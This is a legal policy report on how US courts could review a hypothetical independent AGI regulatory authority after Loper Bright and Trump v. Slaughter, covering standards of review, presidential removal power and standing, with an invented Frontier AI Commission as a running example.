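# Judicial Review of an Independent AGI Authority After Loper Bright

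## What would an AGI authority decide, and how do courts review agencies?

An AGI authority would be a public body with power to license, inspect, suspend or run the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most work. No such body exists. A government that set one up might want to protect its heads from dismissal by the president, so that elections and lobbying could not sway their judgement about danger. That protection would leave a gap in accountability, and the obvious way to fill it is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body's decision was lawful.

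No US agency has a general power over the building of advanced AI models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reviewed the statutes a federal regulator might use. The Federal Aviation Administration can regulate AI in aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration can regulate it in medical devices, but neither power covers the models themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes technical standards but cannot enforce them. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for his 2023 executive order on AI, but that law exists to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark and Scher think it a risky basis for restricting anything. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new statute. Even without one, the Trump administration forced the AI developer Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according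 to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

Members of Congress proposed several such laws that year. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most sweeping proposal in September, which would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. Their bills are in committee. The White House is moving in the opposite direction. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes. After the November midterm elections, the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the new Democratic majorities to press for safety legislation but declined to predict what could pass under divided government, according to its *Priorities And Prospects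 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A cabinet department like the one Sanders and Casar proposed is close to the opposite of an insulated agency, whose heads the president may not dismiss at will.

### The decisions an authority might take

The bills give a fair idea of the powers under discussion, even though none of them describes a full AGI authority.

- Licences. An authority could forbid companies to train or release a model without its permission. Mark and Scher describe gates at three points: before training, before a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and before it sells access to the model over the internet. The Sanders–Casar bill would require government authorisation to develop the most advanced models and approval before their deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.
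- Capability thresholds. Someone has to decide which systems the law covers. The House version of that bill starts from computing power, at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, and the department's secretary would adjust the figure every year. Computing power is easy to count but only a proxy for what a model can do. A threshold that rested on capability itself would need tests, and the authority would have to defend its choice of tests.
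- Inspections. A bipartisan bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
- Orders to suspend. The Sanders–Casar department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company circulated in Congress, is narrower and would let federal authorities step in when a system poses an imminent threat of mass casualties or severe economic harm.
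- A state project. A government could also build AGI itself or take over a company's effort, and the authority would then be deciding how fast to go, with what safeguards and in how much secrecy. Mark and Scher discuss a neighbouring power, the classification of AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act, under which officials would decide what scientists may publish.

These decisions take two legal forms: rules, which bind a whole class of people in future, as a computing threshold would, and orders, which settle one party's case, as a suspension would. Before an agency adopts a rule, it must normally publish a draft and take public comments. The comment period is usually 30 to 60 days, and up to 180 for complex rules, according to Mark and Scher. The agency may skip this step for "good cause", such as an emergency.

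### Why courts are the proposed check

In an ordinary department, accountability runs through the president. Voters who dislike what the Secretary of Transportation does can punish the president who keeps him, and the president can dismiss him. Congress cuts that link when it writes for-cause removal protection into a statute, because the president can then dismiss the official only for stated faults such as neglect of duty. (The Supreme Court struck down most protection of this kind in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026; suppose for now that some version survives.)

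Congress could still amend the statute, cut the budget or summon the officials to a hearing. But a new law takes both chambers and a presidential signature, and none of these steps would do much to help a company whose training run the authority has just stopped. A court can review a single decision at one party's request, and judges have no stake in the agency's budget or reputation.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) describes two problems that legislators and judges both face with an expert agency. Its staff know more than they do, and may drift from the purpose Congress gave them, because an industry has captured them or because of pressures inside the agency. Judges cannot solve the first problem by becoming experts, but they can make the agency give its real reasons, consider the evidence and hear from the public, and then check that it did so. They can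 check this without knowing whether the agency's final answer was right.

Caputo considers these tools sufficient to keep agencies accountable, but he asserts this in a short workshop paper and does not test it. They are plainly an incomplete substitute for a president's power to dismiss officials for foolish decisions. A judge can overturn a decision only if it is unlawful and somebody sues, so a wrong decision would survive review if the authority had made it carefully and documented it well.

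### What a reviewing court does

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the default rules for how federal agencies act and how courts review them. Courts can normally review an agency's decision unless a statute prohibits review or commits the decision to the agency's discretion. In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, Justice Marshall (1971) read the second exception very narrowly, limiting it to the rare statute so broad that a judge has "no law to apply". A drafter who let an AGI authority suspend any project "as it sees fit" would come close to that exception, perhaps without meaning to.

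Courts decide questions of law. Section 706 of the APA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, provides that a reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". The agency makes the initial findings of fact, which the court reviews more or less strictly depending on the standard of review. The agency also decides questions of policy, such as how much risk to tolerate and at what cost, within the limits that Congress set.

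For forty years courts made a large exception on questions of law, known as Chevron deference, by accepting an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The doctrine was named after a 1984 Supreme Court case about the Clean Air Act, and the Court abandoned it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024.

A court reviewing the facts behind an agency's decision normally relies on the administrative record, the material the agency had before it when it decided, rather than gathering its own evidence. *Overton Park* is the classic example. The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a six-lane highway through a 342-acre park in Memphis, which would take 26 acres of it. Federal law barred the money unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative route. The Secretary gave no findings or reasons for his approval, and when local residents and conservation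 groups sued, the government defended him with affidavits prepared for the lawsuit. Two lower courts accepted the affidavits, but the Supreme Court rejected them because they were after-the-fact rationalisations and section 706 requires review of the "whole record". It sent the case back to the trial court for a review based on the papers the Secretary actually had before him. Justice Marshall wrote that if the bare record did not disclose which factors the Secretary had weighed, the judge could ask officials for an explanation.

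The record rule largely limits both sides to the evidence in the file on the day of the decision. An AGI authority could not support a weak decision with a better study that it commissioned after the developer sued, and the developer ordinarily could not bring in new experts to reargue the technical question in court.

### The three standards of review

De novo review means that the court decides the matter afresh. This is now the rule for questions of law but rare for facts. Marshall read the APA as allowing de novo review of facts only when the agency decided an individual case through inadequate fact-finding procedures, or when it goes to court to enforce some other kind of decision and issues come up that it never considered.

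The substantial evidence test applies when the agency decides after a formal, trial-like hearing, or when another statute provides for a hearing record. The judge asks whether the record contains enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach the agency's finding, even if the judge would have found otherwise. Congress could choose this test for an AGI authority by requiring such hearings, though they would slow its decisions somewhat.

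Almost everything else falls under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, which would cover most of what an AGI authority did. The court asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a reasoned explanation. Marshall wanted that inquiry to be "searching and careful" but said judges may not substitute their own judgement for the agency's. The leading case on the demanding form of this test, which lawyers call hard look review, concerned seatbelts.

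In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice White, reviewed a decision by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to scrap a safety standard. The standard required new cars to have "passive restraints", meaning airbags or belts that fasten themselves. In 1977 the agency estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths and over 100,000 serious injuries a year, assuming 60 per cent of new cars had airbags. By 1981 carmakers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of cars, mostly belts that owners could unhook and leave that way. The agency decided that it could no longer count on much benefit from the standard, which would cost $1 billion, and withdrew it entirely.

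White listed four signs of an arbitrary decision. The agency may have relied on factors that Congress did not want it to weigh, or failed to consider an important part of the problem. Its explanation may contradict its own evidence, or be too implausible to attribute to a difference of opinion or to expertise. NHTSA's decision showed the second sign. If detachable belts would not work, the natural response was to require airbags, which the agency still thought effective, but its statement never discussed that option. All nine justices agreed on this point. In court, the industry's lawyers offered reasons against an airbags-only rule, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. White disregarded these reasons because the agency had not given them itself.

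White's treatment of the belts matters more for a regulator with uncertain science. Surveys of Volkswagen Rabbit owners had found belt use of 34 per cent with manual belts and 84 per cent with automatic ones. NHTSA refused to generalise from this, because those cars would not start with the belt unfastened and their buyers were not typical. White accepted that refusal because how far a study generalises is a matter for the agency's expertise. He also accepted that an agency may withdraw a rule because of serious uncertainty, but it cannot simply recite the words "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the evidence it has, and usually why it is acting before looking for more. NHTSA had overlooked that an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody unhooks it again, so inertia favours its use.

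Four justices thought this part too strict. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting from it, found the agency's explanation adequate and added that a new administration, brought in by voters, is entitled to reweigh a programme's costs and benefits. An insulated authority mostly could not use that argument. Its commissioners would not answer to the new president, so they could hardly cite his election as a reason for changing course. They would have to rely on their evidence and reasoning alone, which is what hard look review examines.

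Mark and Scher apply the *State Farm* test to the criteria an agency might use to judge AI models. The agency would need evidence for each criterion, consistent application, and a reasonable basis for finding that a particular model failed. They worry that the research and rulemaking would take longer than a criterion stays valid, since both capabilities and safety techniques change within months. The worry is fair, but *State Farm* gives agencies more room than it suggests, because Justice White's opinion did not demand certainty. An authority would have a decent chance in court if it acknowledged that its test was ageing and explained why the test was still the best available, but it would probably lose if it applied the test without addressing the problem.

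### What a court can order

While a case is pending, a court can grant a stay, which suspends the agency's decision. Section 705 of the APA allows this to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury, and the agency may also postpone its own decision if justice requires. Judges usually weigh how likely the challenger is to win, whether the challenger would suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, the harm a stay would do to others, and the public interest. In *Overton Park*, the Supreme Court used a stay to halt highway construction before ruling on the merits.

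A court that finds a serious flaw in an agency's decision can vacate, or cancel, the decision under its statutory power to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action. It can also remand the matter, sending it back for the agency to decide again. Courts often do both, but they sometimes remand without vacatur, so that the decision stays in force while the agency fixes its reasoning. They do not set aside decisions for harmless mistakes. Section 706 also lets a court compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, which would matter if an AGI authority failed to act on evidence of danger.

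A court does not normally make the decision itself. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court sent the question back to the agency instead of restoring the passive restraint standard. The Secretary of Transportation then adopted a new standard for all new cars, with a four-year phase-in from September 1986, according to a later U.S. Department of Justice brief. The insurers who had sued got roughly what they wanted, about five years after the agency withdrew the original rule.

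### An invented case: the Frontier AI Commission

This report uses an invented case as a running example. Congress creates by statute a five-member Frontier AI Commission, whose members the president can remove only for cause. The statute lets the Commission suspend "development of any AI system that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm". Based on partly classified test results, the Commission orders one developer to immediately halt a training run for six months. The halt costs the developer $5 billion, and the developer sues.

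The order decides one company's case, so the judge would apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test unless the statute calls for a trial-like hearing. The meaning of "unreasonable risk" is at least partly a legal question for the judge, while interpreting the test results is up to the Commission. The record would hold those results, the staff's analysis and whatever the developer managed to submit, which may be little because the order took effect immediately. Under *State Farm*, the developer's best argument is probably that the Commission never discussed a milder measure, such as letting the run continue on machines without internet access and with inspectors present. The Commission would have a strong answer if the order explains why that measure would not have been enough, but the court would not accept an explanation that the Commission's lawyers first offer after the developer sues.

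The ruling on a stay may matter more than the final judgment, because a six-month order could easily expire before the court finishes its review. The APA does not provide for money damages, so the developer could not recover its $5 billion through this suit even if it won, and it would argue that this makes the injury irreparable. The Commission would answer that the catastrophe it fears is also irreparable. The judge would have to weigh the two harms within days, with part of the evidence classified.

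## Can Congress still shield such an authority from the president?

Congress probably cannot shield an AGI authority from the president if that authority can give orders to companies. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the Constitution forbids Congress from protecting the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal at will. The FTC polices unfair competition and consumer deception, and dozens of other agencies share its basic design. A few kinds of official may keep their protection, and Congress can still constrain a president in other ways.

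### What the Court overruled

Five commissioners run the FTC, each serving a seven-year term. The statute allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of these grounds, telling them instead that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. A trial judge ruled for her, and the appeals court refused to suspend the ruling because the Supreme Court had upheld the same limits on removing FTC commissioners ninety years earlier.

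In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two years into his term. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for back pay and won unanimously. Justice Sutherland accepted that a president may dismiss "purely executive" officers at will, as the Court had held in *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a postmaster. But the FTC wrote reports for Congress, advised courts on antitrust remedies and judged charges of unfair competition. Sutherland called this work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and concluded that the FTC exercised no executive power.

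Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority in 2026, started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that a president, who cannot carry out the laws alone, cannot answer for what his subordinates do unless he can dismiss them. Roberts found the same view in the First Congress, which in 1789 debated who could remove the heads of the first departments and settled on the president. Since *Humphrey's*, the Court had classified most of what the FTC does as executive. It decided in 1976 that suing on the government's behalf was executive, and in 1983 that making rules that bind private parties was too. In 1988 it conceded that even the FTC of 1935 had held some executive power. Roberts thought these decisions left *Humphrey's* covering only agencies with no executive power, and the majority overruled it to the extent that it covered any others.

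He also rejected the argument that Congress had relied on the old rule. He wrote that independent agencies are insulated from the president but not from politics, and that they often end up more dependent on Congress.

### Which powers bring an agency under the president?

Roberts named three powers of the FTC. It issues rules with the force of law, investigates companies and decides cases against them in-house, and sues in the government's name. Most of the decisions proposed for an AGI authority would use one of these powers. A computing threshold for licences would be a binding rule, and an order to halt a training run would be an in-house decision against one company.

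Congress could probably still shield an institute's directors from removal by the president if the institute only tested models and reported the results to Congress. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and he cited an earlier distinction between enforcement and powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Such an institute could warn about a training run but not stop it. It is less clear whether it could force a company to hand over a model for testing, because Roberts counted the FTC's investigations of businesses as part of its enforcement work.

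### The dissent and Gorsuch's warning

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, thought the majority had misread the history. The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and the delegates who drafted it did not discuss the subject. On her account, the First Congress decided that the president could remove officers without the Senate's consent, but not whether Congress could limit his reasons. Roberts replied that the two questions are the same, because Congress cannot limit a power that comes from the Constitution.

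Sotomayor's examples from the founding period are suggestive but rather weak precedents for the FTC. The Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed the national debt, included the Chief Justice and the Vice President, whom the president could not fire, but its other three members were cabinet secretaries, whom he could. Her evidence is stronger from 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose members the president could remove only for cause. Congress later set up dozens of similar agencies, and more than a dozen presidents accepted the arrangement. The majority answered that long practice cannot make an unconstitutional arrangement lawful.

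The justices' dispute over history reflects a disagreement about what independence is for. Roberts wanted voters to know whom to blame and to be able to vote the president out. Sotomayor agreed that accountability matters but said that stability, expertise and impartiality do too. She wrote that some decisions should not depend on whom officeholders owe a favour, and her first example was nuclear energy. She also pointed out that presidents already influenced independent agencies by choosing their chairs and shaping their budgets. In her view, Congress and the president should decide how to balance these values, and voters can punish them for getting it wrong.

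Her argument applies well to an AGI authority, whose decisions would be technical and worth billions to a handful of companies. Roberts' strongest reply was that her side offered no workable limit. If Congress need only act reasonably, he argued, it could put the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Department of Justice beyond presidential control. Sotomayor noted that Congress had never done so in ninety years under *Humphrey's*.

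Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about what would follow. Congress had given independent agencies power to write rules and judge disputes, and all of that power now belongs in practice to the president. Had Congress known this, Gorsuch wrote, it would "very possibly not" have delegated so much. He imagined a company out of favour with the White House that survives an investigation by one agency, only to face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution under a third. Congress could not easily take the powers back, because a president would veto the bill and an override needs two-thirds of both chambers. Gorsuch wanted the courts to enforce limits on delegation instead, including the major questions doctrine.

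Congress would be better placed in one respect when writing a new AI statute, because it would know from the start that it was giving every power to the president, including presidents its current majority dislikes. It could set the powers to expire unless Congress voted to renew them, so a president could not keep them by vetoing a repeal.

### What the Court left open

On the same day, the Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. President Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued, and held that the Fed's for-cause protection is constitutional. Roberts traced that protection to the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private shareholders chose most or all of the banks'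 directors, and Alexander Hamilton had argued that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin the First Bank's credit.

An AI regulator would struggle to claim this exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for founding-era analogues when other officials ask for protection, and no body outside the president's control licensed a dangerous technology in 1791. The regulator's best argument would be the principle that some decisions do harm if people even suspect political motives. Sotomayor asked why that principle should stop at monetary policy, and Justice Barrett, dissenting in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between *Cook* and *Slaughter*. But only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, so a regulator would probably have to persuade both of them.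 Kavanaugh said he protected the Fed because its status had long been settled, which would not be true of a new agency. Even the three dissenters in *Slaughter* might object if the authority ran a state AGI project with military uses, because Sotomayor accepted that Congress may not stop a president from carrying out his own functions in war and foreign affairs.

Roberts also set aside non-Article III courts, such as the Tax Court, whose judges lack the life tenure that Article III of the Constitution gives ordinary federal judges. Congress might try to create a specialist court of this kind for disputes over AI licences. Its judges could perhaps have secure terms, but they would only hear cases that others brought. Officials answerable to the president would still write the thresholds and decide which companies to pursue.

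The third gap concerns inferior officers, who work under a presidential appointee. The Court held in 1886 that Congress may protect some of them from dismissal, and the *Slaughter* majority did not mention that decision. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said the logic of his position extended to inferior officers. The question is unsettled even at the Fed, where *Cook* did not resolve whether a president can fire the heads of the regional Reserve Banks, according to Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter*.

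This question could matter a good deal to an AGI authority, because its chief scientist and senior inspectors would write the analysis in the administrative record, and a court can do little with a record whose authors were afraid to write down bad news. Ordinary civil service rules may not protect these staff either. Gorsuch noted that in 2026 the administration had moved tens of thousands more posts, including some in independent agencies, into a category that those rules do not cover.

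### The tools that remain

Three days after the ruling, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) set out what Congress can still do.

- Quorums. Congress can forbid a commission to act unless a set number of members are present. The Senate then gains influence, because it can refuse to confirm new members.
- Supermajority votes. On most commissions the president's party holds a bare majority of the seats, so a higher voting threshold would require the consent of at least one member from the other party.
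- Senate consent. The Constitution already requires it for the heads of agencies, and Congress could extend it to inferior officers such as a chief scientist.
- Procedural duties. The Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies must act, such as those in the APA.
- Withdrawal of powers. Congress can take powers back, divide them among several agencies or abolish an agency altogether.

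The Research Service warns that quorums and supermajorities could leave an agency slow or unable to act. A further difficulty for an AGI authority is that these rules mostly restrain a president who wants to use the authority and do little about one who wants it to do nothing. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to halt a training run, and three members belong to the president's party. He needs at least one opposition vote to halt a run by a company he dislikes. But he can dismiss the two opposition members, as Trump did at the FTC, which leaves the commission unable to halt any run.

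How much this matters depends on what the statute allows when the commission cannot vote. If companies need a licence before they train a large model, an empty commission grants no licences, and the industry will press the president to fill the seats. If companies may train until the commission stops them, a president who opposes regulation can prevent it by leaving the seats empty. A drafter who worries more about presidents neglecting the commission than abusing it should prefer licences to suspension orders, though licensing also gives the president more to withhold from companies he dislikes.

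### The Frontier AI Commission after *Slaughter*

A court would probably strike down the invented Commission's for-cause clause, because an order to halt the training run binds a private company, which is squarely within what Roberts called executive power. The rest of the statute would probably survive, since the Court's practice has been to strike out only the invalid removal clause. The president would then control a Commission with all the powers that Congress had meant for an independent one. Congress could guard against this with a fallback clause ending the power to suspend if a court struck down the removal protection. A court would have good reason to follow that clause, since courts ask in these cases what Congress would have wanted.

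Without a fallback clause, a president who wants the halt lifted after a month can dismiss commissioners until the rest agree with him. The new majority would still have to give reasons for changing course, and under *State Farm* it could not ignore the test results the Commission had relied on. But it could invoke Justice Rehnquist's point that a new administration may weigh costs and benefits differently, an argument that an insulated body mostly lacks. If the president instead wanted a halt imposed to punish a developer that had crossed him, the developer could ask a court to look for gaps in the Commission's reasoning. But judges are normally confined to the record, so the court might never learn that a call from the president had prompted the order.

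In the United States, courts reviewing an AGI authority would mostly be reviewing an agency that answers to an elected president. Voters could hold the president responsible for its policy, so the courts' more pressing task would be to catch favouritism and decisions made for unrecorded reasons.

The original problem of experts whom no elected official can dismiss remains in countries whose constitutions allow such regulators. It would also remain in America if the Court extended the Fed's exception to AI. Judges would then review dismissals as well as the authority's decisions, because *Cook* makes dismissals reviewable. The Court held that a Fed governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to respond. It also set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. According to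 Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026), a president who establishes cause more carefully than Trump did could still remove a governor. A president who tried to remove a protected AI commissioner over a reckless decision would have to convince a judge that the decision showed unfitness for the office, and that he was not simply seeking a more congenial replacement.

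## Who could sue, and over which decisions?

Judges can catch favouritism or careless reasoning at an AGI authority only if someone has the right to sue. A company that the authority ordered to stop could almost always sue. A citizen who thought the authority too lenient usually could not, and hardly anyone might be able to challenge a government-run project. Congress can expand or narrow the right to sue, but only within limits.

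### Whose injury counts

A plaintiff in a federal court needs standing, meaning a concrete injury, present or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservation groups challenged a rule that excused federal agencies from consulting the Interior Department about endangered species when funding projects abroad. Two members had visited the habitats of crocodiles in Egypt and elephants in Sri Lanka and hoped to go back some day. Justice Scalia found no imminent injury because neither had concrete plans to return. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, but he held that plaintiffs must still show an injury.

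Under Scalia's opinion, there is ordinarily "little question" that a plaintiff whom the government is regulating has standing. A plaintiff who complains that the government regulates somebody else too little has to show much more, including how the other party would respond if the court ruled against the government. *What's Standing After Lujan* (1992) identified this distinction as central to the opinion and linked it to a worry about interference with the executive branch. Chief Justice Roberts' reasoning in *Slaughter* is similar, because both opinions make the president answerable for how vigorously officials enforce the law.

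Secrecy makes standing even harder to establish. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They feared that it was listening to their own calls, and some had paid to travel and meet contacts in person. The Court held, 5–4, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that plaintiffs cannot create standing by spending money on precautions. Because the programme was secret, the plaintiffs could not prove that anybody had listened to them. The majority rejected their argument that they should have standing because otherwise nobody could sue. In other cases the Court has accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, so plaintiffs do not always have to show that an injury is "certainly impending".

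Businesses that deal with the regulated company can establish standing more easily. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that bound only carmakers, because the rules would cut fuel sales. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models led to a suit by a similar plaintiff. The Commerce Department had ordered only that foreign nationals lose access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and switched both off for everyone, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Losing such a right is a concrete injury, so Legion probably had standing.

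### Final decisions, requests and withdrawals

The APA allows courts to review only "final agency action" unless another statute provides for review. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. An order to halt a training run easily meets this test, but an inspector's critical report normally does not.

Informal pressure is hard to challenge in court. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners and said in its announcement that the government had asked for this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the practice licensing without a statute. The Center is a critic of the administration, but the description seems fair. A court would still struggle to find anything to set aside,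 because OpenAI was legally free to refuse. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model also has little reason to sue.

An agency can also end a case by withdrawing the decision being challenged. Commerce withdrew its controls on the two Anthropic models about a week after Legion sued, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. In a D.C. Circuit (2007) case, the State Department ended its policy of denying an arms exporter's licence applications while the exporter was appealing, and the judges dismissed the appeal as moot. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to be fully litigated and are likely to recur between the same parties. A developer subject to repeated short suspensions could use this exception, but one suspended only once might not be able to.

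### Refusals and delays

Courts are reluctant to review an agency's failure to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for that unapproved purpose, and the agency declined. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Supreme Court, held that a decision not to enforce is presumptively "committed to agency discretion", an exception to judicial review that Justice Marshall had read narrowly in *Overton Park*. Rehnquist reasoned that an agency has to choose which violations deserve its limited staff, that it does not coerce anyone by doing nothing, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict. The presumption can be rebutted if Congress has given the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed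 to an Agency's Discretion* explains.

Nuclear power offers a close parallel to AI. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes a case in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused challengers' request for enforcement action. The appeals court dismissed their petition because it found no sufficient standards for judging the refusal in the Atomic Energy Act or the Commission's own rules. It also rejected the claim that the Commission had abdicated its responsibilities.

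Courts can compel an agency to act only in narrow circumstances. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmentalists argued that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land that Congress had told it to preserve for possible wilderness status. Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, held that a judge can order only a discrete action that the law requires. A court could therefore order an AGI authority to publish a testing standard within 180 days if a statute required it, but a duty to "keep AI development safe" would be too broad to enforce in this way.

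Outsiders' best route to court is to petition for a rule and challenge the denial. Anyone may petition an agency to make a rule, and *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) allows courts to review a refusal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly for foreign policy reasons. Five justices held that its reasons had to come from the Clean Air Act. They found standing because Massachusetts was losing coastline and because states deserve "special solicitude" as plaintiffs. Review of such refusals is "extremely limited", however, and the ruling entitled the states only to a better-reasoned decision. The EPA published the finding the states wanted in December 2009, ten years after the original petition.

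Withdrawing permission that an agency has already given falls between these cases. *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, a 2014 ruling discussed in a Harvard Law Review comment, upheld the agency's decision not to withdraw approval from potentially dangerous animal drugs. The statute required withdrawal if the agency found a drug unsafe after a hearing. The FDA had proposed in 1977 to withdraw approval for certain antibiotics in feed but never held the hearing, and two of the three judges held that it did not have to. An AGI authority whose statute had the same wording could leave a licence in place by never holding a hearing.

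### The Frontier AI Commission, sued from both sides

The developer in the running example meets every requirement to sue and could file the same afternoon. It loses $5 billion, the order is final, and "unreasonable risk" is a standard a judge can apply.

Now suppose the Commission sees the same test results and votes three to two to let the run continue. An epidemiologist sues, arguing that the system could help somebody make a pandemic virus. Injury may be easier to show than it looks. In a 2006 case about a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, the D.C. Circuit held that a lifetime skin cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000 was enough injury for an environmental group with nearly half a million members to sue. Some AI researchers give far higher odds of catastrophe, though a court would want evidence behind the number. She would have more trouble showing that a halt would reduce the risk,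 because other companies might train a similar system within months.

Even if she had standing, *Chaney* would probably defeat her, because the statute "lets" the Commission suspend development but does not require it to. She could instead petition for a rule, perhaps one requiring extra safeguards above a certain capability, and challenge a denial. A state would have a better chance, but it would probably get only a fuller explanation, and the training run would be over by then.

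A rival developer might be the most effective critic of a lax authority. If the Commission excuses one developer from safeguards that a rival has paid for, the rival can point to lost business. But the rival's interest is commercial, so it has no reason to complain about leniency that the whole industry enjoys.

### When the government builds the system itself

A government-run AGI project would have no licence holder to sue over a suspension. Nationalization is a remote prospect, but a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department draw up oversight options that include "potential nationalization", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

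A company whose laboratory the government seized could sue, as steel companies did in 1952 when President Truman took over their mills. They won in under two months. If the government built its own laboratory, the plaintiffs would be people with narrower complaints, such as a researcher who lost a security clearance or neighbours worried about a data centre's water use. The neighbours could demand a better environmental study, but the court would not review whether the system was safe. Taxpayers generally have no standing to challenge how the government spends money, and *Clapper* would stop most people who only suspected that a secret system affected them.

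The APA does not cover the president's own decisions. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts had lost a seat in Congress because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees overseas. The Court held that the Secretary's census report was not final, because the president could still change it, and that the president is not an "agency" under the APA. If Congress left the decision to start the next training run to the president, nobody could challenge that decision as arbitrary. People could still bring constitutional claims, and courts often hear suits against the officials who carry out a presidential order, but both kinds of suit need an injured plaintiff.

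### How far Congress can open or close the courts

Congress cannot abolish the injury requirement, as *Lujan* showed, but it can make injuries easier to show. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters had standing because a statute entitled them to information they had not received. A duty to publish safety tests would probably help an outsider sue for the results. Congress can also require the authority to act by a deadline, by writing "shall" instead of "may". Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, any person may petition the EPA for a rule and go to court if it refuses or does not respond within 90 days. The judge then decides the matter afresh, a far stronger form of review than in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, though the plaintiff still needs standing.

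Congress can also restrict review. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), a meat dealer had sold beef above the wartime maximum price. The statute allowed challenges to price rules only by protesting to the price administrator within 60 days and then going to a special court. Yakus had not used that route, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction even though he had not been allowed to argue at trial that the price was unlawful. Congress must speak clearly, however, to bar constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee who told it that he was gay, under a statute that let its director dismiss anyone when he deemed it advisable. The Court barred the employee's APA claim but let his constitutional claims proceed. After *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), outsiders who want to challenge a licence may first have to win admission to the agency's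 own proceeding.

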